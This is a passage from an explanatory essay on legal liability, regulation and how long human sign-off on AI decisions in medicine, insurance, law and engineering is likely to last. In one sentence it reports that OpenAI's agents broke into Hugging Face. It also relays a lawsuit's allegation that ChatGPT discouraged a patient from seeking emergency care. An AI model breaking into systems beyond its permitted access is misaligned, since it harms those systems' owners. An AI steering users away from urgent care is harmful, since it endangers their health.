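In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a medical device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, because federal law pre-empts, or displaces, state law. Most AI devices go through a less demanding process that usually requires no clinical data, so Simon expects many lawsuits against their makers. If more AI devices went through full approval, injured patients would have to seek compensation from the doctor and the hospital instead, which would make the doctor's signature more useful to the maker.

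Broader federal pre-emption could override state rules that require human sign-off. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such efforts threaten laws written for AI, such as California's rule on who may deny patients treatment, more directly than ordinary negligence law. Leading the Future, a group of political funds backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour national rules over state ones.

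### Sending the work out of reach

Firms can also reduce the claims against them by choosing where to operate or how to describe their product. Crootof and colleagues list this kind of regulatory arbitrage as a reason firms keep a human and also as a reason they remove one. Since 2016, for example, US law has exempted some medical software from device regulation if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation.

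Moving the work abroad does less to avoid liability while someone at home still has to sign off on it. In 2024 the Radiology Group, based in Atlanta, paid $3.1 million to settle a federal lawsuit over its use of unlicensed workers in India to interpret patients' scans. According to AI Standard of Care, a website that tracks such cases, radiologists approved some of the results in as little as 30 seconds. The company could be sued in the United States even though most American claims could not reach the workers.

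Patients can bypass a doctor's sign-off by asking a chatbot. According to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*, Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, is suing OpenAI for negligence and for practising medicine without a licence. He alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly discouraged him from seeking emergency care before a blood clot in his lung almost killed him. Because no doctor signed off on the advice, his claim is directly against the developer. In England, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee. But developers can foresee that people will ask chatbots for medical advice. Someone who ran a downloaded model on a home computer would have more trouble finding anyone to sue.

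### What could keep a person in place

Very large losses can justify review even when errors are rare. A system that makes one mistake in 100,000 decisions, at $20 million each, causes an average loss of $200 per decision, the same as the insurer's system at a 1% error rate. A careful $60 review could still be worth its cost. But a specialist who reviews eight decisions a day would see an error only about once in 50 years, and would probably miss it. A firm in this position needs reviewers who practise on planted errors, or a supervisor who can halt the system before a fault spreads.

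The difficulty of proving causation also slows the reversal. A patient who sues a doctor for not using AI must show that it would probably have led to a better result. Clyde & Co expect this to be difficult if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have recommended at the time. If the doctor reasonably relied on AI that was wrong, the claim against the doctor fails, and the patient has to pursue the developer instead. Hospitals might prefer that outcome, but courts may not let them benefit from missing records. Berz argues that judges can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep information under its control. This encourages hospitals to keep good logs, which they can do with or without a human reviewer.

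Some rules don't depend on error rates. The European right not to be subject to solely automated decisions would still apply to a system that made no errors, although in Britain a company can now satisfy it in most cases by offering human intervention after the decision.

New accidents could lead to stricter laws, which some European and American legislators wanted after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But stricter liability wouldn't necessarily bring back human reviewers, since even a strictly liable company will automate fully once errors are rare enough.

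### Where sign-off should last longest

Catalini and colleagues expect AI to take over measurable work first, regardless of its prestige or the training it used to require. Human sign-off should also end first in measurable work, because a firm that can count its system's errors can show a court, an insurer or a regulator that it no longer needs the reviewer. The table compares six kinds of work. Few firms publish their error rates, so the comparison is based partly on judgement.

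| Work | AI's errors | Loss from one error | When errors come to light | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | About a fifth of the human rate for injury crashes | Up to several deaths | At once | The state permits the company |
| Deciding home-insurance claims | Rarely published | Usually thousands of dollars | Often never | Weak |
| Renewing prescriptions | Low in early trials | Usually small, sometimes fatal | Weeks or months | Strong, with exceptions |
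| Reading scans | Fewer than specialists in some tests | Often severe | Months or years | Strong |
| Filing court documents | Invented cases still common | A lost case | Days for a false citation, perhaps never for a bad argument | Strong and personal |
| Designing a bridge | Little public evidence | Many deaths | Perhaps decades | Strong where the law requires a seal |

Of the five kinds of decision that still have human sign-off, home-insurance claims will probably lose it first, even though their errors are hard to see. No licensing requirement prevents the change, and policyholders don't sue over wrong refusals they never discover. Prescription renewals for stable patients taking low-risk drugs should be next.

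Radiologists have much stronger protection, but their accuracy can be measured, because biopsies and later scans eventually show who was right. Hospitals may therefore stop having radiologists approve every scan and have them review only the difficult ones, perhaps first in screening, where most scans are normal and hospitals can follow large numbers of patients.

Court filings will probably keep their human signatures for longer. Software can already check whether a cited case exists, so citations to nonexistent cases, lawyers' most embarrassing errors, may soon disappear. But it is hard to measure whether a different argument would have won, and a judge wants someone in the courtroom to question and, if necessary, punish.

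Sign-off should last longest on large, unusual structures. Ground conditions differ from bridge to bridge, so an AI's good record on earlier bridges is weaker evidence about the next one than a million miles of city driving is about the next mile. An error may stay hidden until a flood 30 years later, when the AI's developer may have gone out of business. The engineer's fee is also small compared with the cost of a collapse, so dropping the sign-off would save the client little, even if the AI were very reliable.
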